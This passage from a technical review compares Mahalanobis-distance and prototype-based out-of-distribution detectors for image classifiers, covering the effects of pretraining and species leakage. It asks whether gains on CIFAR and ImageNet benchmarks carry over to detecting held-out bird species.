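Here $d_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. Suppose a known bird has squared distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10 to four prototypes, and an unseen bird has 2, 4, 4 and 6. The nearest prototype is equally close in both cases, but the squared distances have variances of 12 and 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores are 0.8 and 1.8, so the unseen bird now looks less familiar.

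The table shows averages over three networks trained on ImageNet (a ResNet-50 and two transformers), calculated from the results for each dataset:

| Score | Far, AUROC / FPR95 | Near, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 84.7% / 58.4% | 74.8% / 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.2% / 51.8% | 71.2% / 79.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 93.9% / 32.2% | 78.5% / 70.2% |
| MahaVar | 94.4% / 29.6% | 80.0% / 67.5% |

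Scaling accounts for most of the improvement, raising AUROC by more than 7 points in both groups. The variance adds 1.4 points on near images and 0.5 on far ones. Even with both changes, the detector accepts about two in three near images at the usual threshold.

Kim and Yoon justify the variance term with neural collapse. If the class means are equally far apart and every embedding has length 1, the variance depends on how much of the embedding lies in the directions that the class means span. Embeddings of known images should lie mostly in those directions, while those of unknown images may lie partly outside them. MahaVar therefore uses information that the relative distance cancels. In their theorem, the advantage disappears when an unknown image's embedding lies entirely within the span, as an unseen gull's will if the network encodes only what separates the known species.

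The theory also requires enough dimensions to keep all the class means equally far apart. Averaged over near and far sets, AUROC rose by 1.2 points on the ResNet-50, which has 2,048 dimensions for 1,000 classes, and by 0.3 points on a transformer with 768 dimensions. A bird network with 200 species would easily have enough dimensions.

Scaling and the relative distance seem to solve partly the same problem. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a 2026 conference presentation, compares plain and relative distances on ImageNet after scaling all embeddings to length 1. On near images, the error rate (probably FPR95) was 59.0% with the plain distance and 57.8% with the relative distance. On far images, the rates were 20.6% and 21.7%. The relative distance's advantage, which was large in OpenOOD, was only about a point on near images. Choosing the amount of scaling from known images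 alone, instead of always scaling to length 1, lowered the plain distance's error on near images to 57.8%, the same as the relative distance had with length-1 scaling.

### Features from large-scale pretraining

If a detector misses species because its network never learned the relevant markings, a network trained on many more images should help. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan made an early case for this in 2021 using a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, they raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from about 85% to more than 96%, far above any result in the tables for networks trained only on CIFAR-100. However, ImageNet-21K includes animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the transformer had already learned to recognise most of the "unknown" objects.

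Newer results with CLIP are less encouraging for similar classes. In the ImageNet tests by Wu and colleagues, comparing images with class names in CLIP gave a far AUROC 8 points above the softmax score of a ResNet-50, but a near AUROC 7 points below it. Switching DynProto from the ResNet-50 to CLIP had a similar but smaller effect, raising its far result by 2.5 points and lowering its near result by 1.3. The ResNet-50's advantage on near classes may come from training on ImageNet's own labels, whereas CLIP was trained on a broader collection and not on this list of classes.

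Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of the unknown images and showed that DINOv2 embeddings contain a lot of information about unseen objects. A method based on prototype distance doesn't use such examples, so it may do much worse on the same embeddings. APEX uses DINOv2 only to choose the number of prototypes and then trains a smaller network for detection, so its results don't show how well distances between DINOv2 embeddings would work.

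Pretraining on more kinds of organism doesn't guarantee better detection either, since BioCLIP did worse than an ImageNet network in the African wildlife test.

### Is a held-out species still unseen?

A species can be missing from the detector's list and still appear in thousands of pretraining images. Whether a test on that species is valid depends on what the designer wants to predict. Suppose a nature reserve lists 150 birds and leaves out the house sparrow. Testing with house sparrows gives a realistic estimate of how well the detector will flag them at the reserve, because the same pretrained network will be used there. If the aim is to notice a species that hardly anyone has photographed, the same test makes the detector look better than it is.

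Pretraining can help through leakage, but it can also teach general features, such as leg colour and bill shape, that describe species absent from the pretraining data. The CIFAR-100 experiment by Dietterich and Guyer is evidence of this second effect that leakage cannot explain, because none of the 80 additional training classes was among the unknowns.

Pretraining can also teach the network about the held-out species. If the species has its own label in the pretraining data, training pushes its images away from those of its relatives. This separation helps the detector, but a truly new species would not have it. Pretraining without labels helps less directly, but the network still learns from the species' appearance.

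A controlled experiment could measure the leakage by training one network on a large image collection and another on the same collection without any images of the held-out species, then comparing how well each detects those species. Removing those images from CLIP's training data would be difficult, because a caption such as "birds at the harbour" doesn't identify the species of gull in the picture.

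Lang and colleagues trained their networks from random starting values, so their bird results contain no leakage from pretraining. But comparing these results with those of a pretrained network wouldn't show how much leakage contributed, because their networks also lacked the general features that a larger collection could provide.

### From CIFAR and ImageNet to held-out species

The gains on far images are large and appear in several independent papers. Much less evidence shows that they carry over to held-out species. The table lists results that come closest to such a test, with the AUROC of each method and of a simpler alternative:

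| Method | Unknown classes | AUROC | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 26 held-out dog breeds | 74.0% | 74.0% (softmax) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 26 held-out dog breeds | 76.3% | 74.0% (softmax) |
| Hyperbolic prototypes | half of the CIFAR-100 classes | 82.6% | 77.8% (ordinary network) |
| PALM | CIFAR-10, for a CIFAR-100 network | 70.2% | 76.3% (softmax) |
| PID | CIFAR-10, for a CIFAR-100 network | 67.7% | 76.3% (softmax) |
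| Mahalanobis++ | SSB-hard | 71.5% | 70.8% (softmax) |
| MahaVar | SSB-hard | 73.0% | 70.8% (softmax) |
| DynProto, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard | 86.3% | 72.2% (softmax) |

None of these tests uses held-out bird species as the unknown classes. The dog breeds in the experiment by Long and colleagues are the closest match, because the known and unknown classes differ in small details and the network had not been trained on the unknown breeds. On these breeds, CIDER's advantage disappears and the relative distance gains only 2.3 points. The larger gains of the hyperbolic prototypes and DynProto come from tests with less similar classes or with a stream containing many unknown images.

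Bird collections also have far fewer photographs per class than the datasets used to develop these methods. CUB provides about 30 training images per species, compared with 500 per class in CIFAR-100 and about 1,300 in ImageNet. APEX would rarely give such a species a second prototype. If an extra cluster adds 1,000 parameters, its rule requires the log-likelihood to improve by about 57 per photograph when there are 30 photographs, but only by about 6 when there are 500. A species whose males and females look different might therefore get only one prototype.

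The detector would also estimate the covariance matrix poorly. With 2,048 dimensions, the matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries, which the detector would have to estimate from roughly 5,900 photographs. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts estimates between about 0.16 and 2.6, compared with 0.92 to 1.08 on ImageNet. Because of these errors, Mahalanobis distance would overweight some directions and underweight others. In the simple model of a small shift among many dimensions, this reduces the separation between known and unseen birds by about a fifth.

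Scaling and the relative distance would plausibly still help with birds, because the problems they address don't depend on the type of image. But the dog results suggest an improvement of only a few points, much less than on far images. Neither method requires retraining, and nor does MahaVar, so researchers could test all three on the bird network that Lang and colleagues trained from scratch. With 745 known species and about 210,000 photographs, that test would avoid leakage and most of the problem with the covariance matrix.
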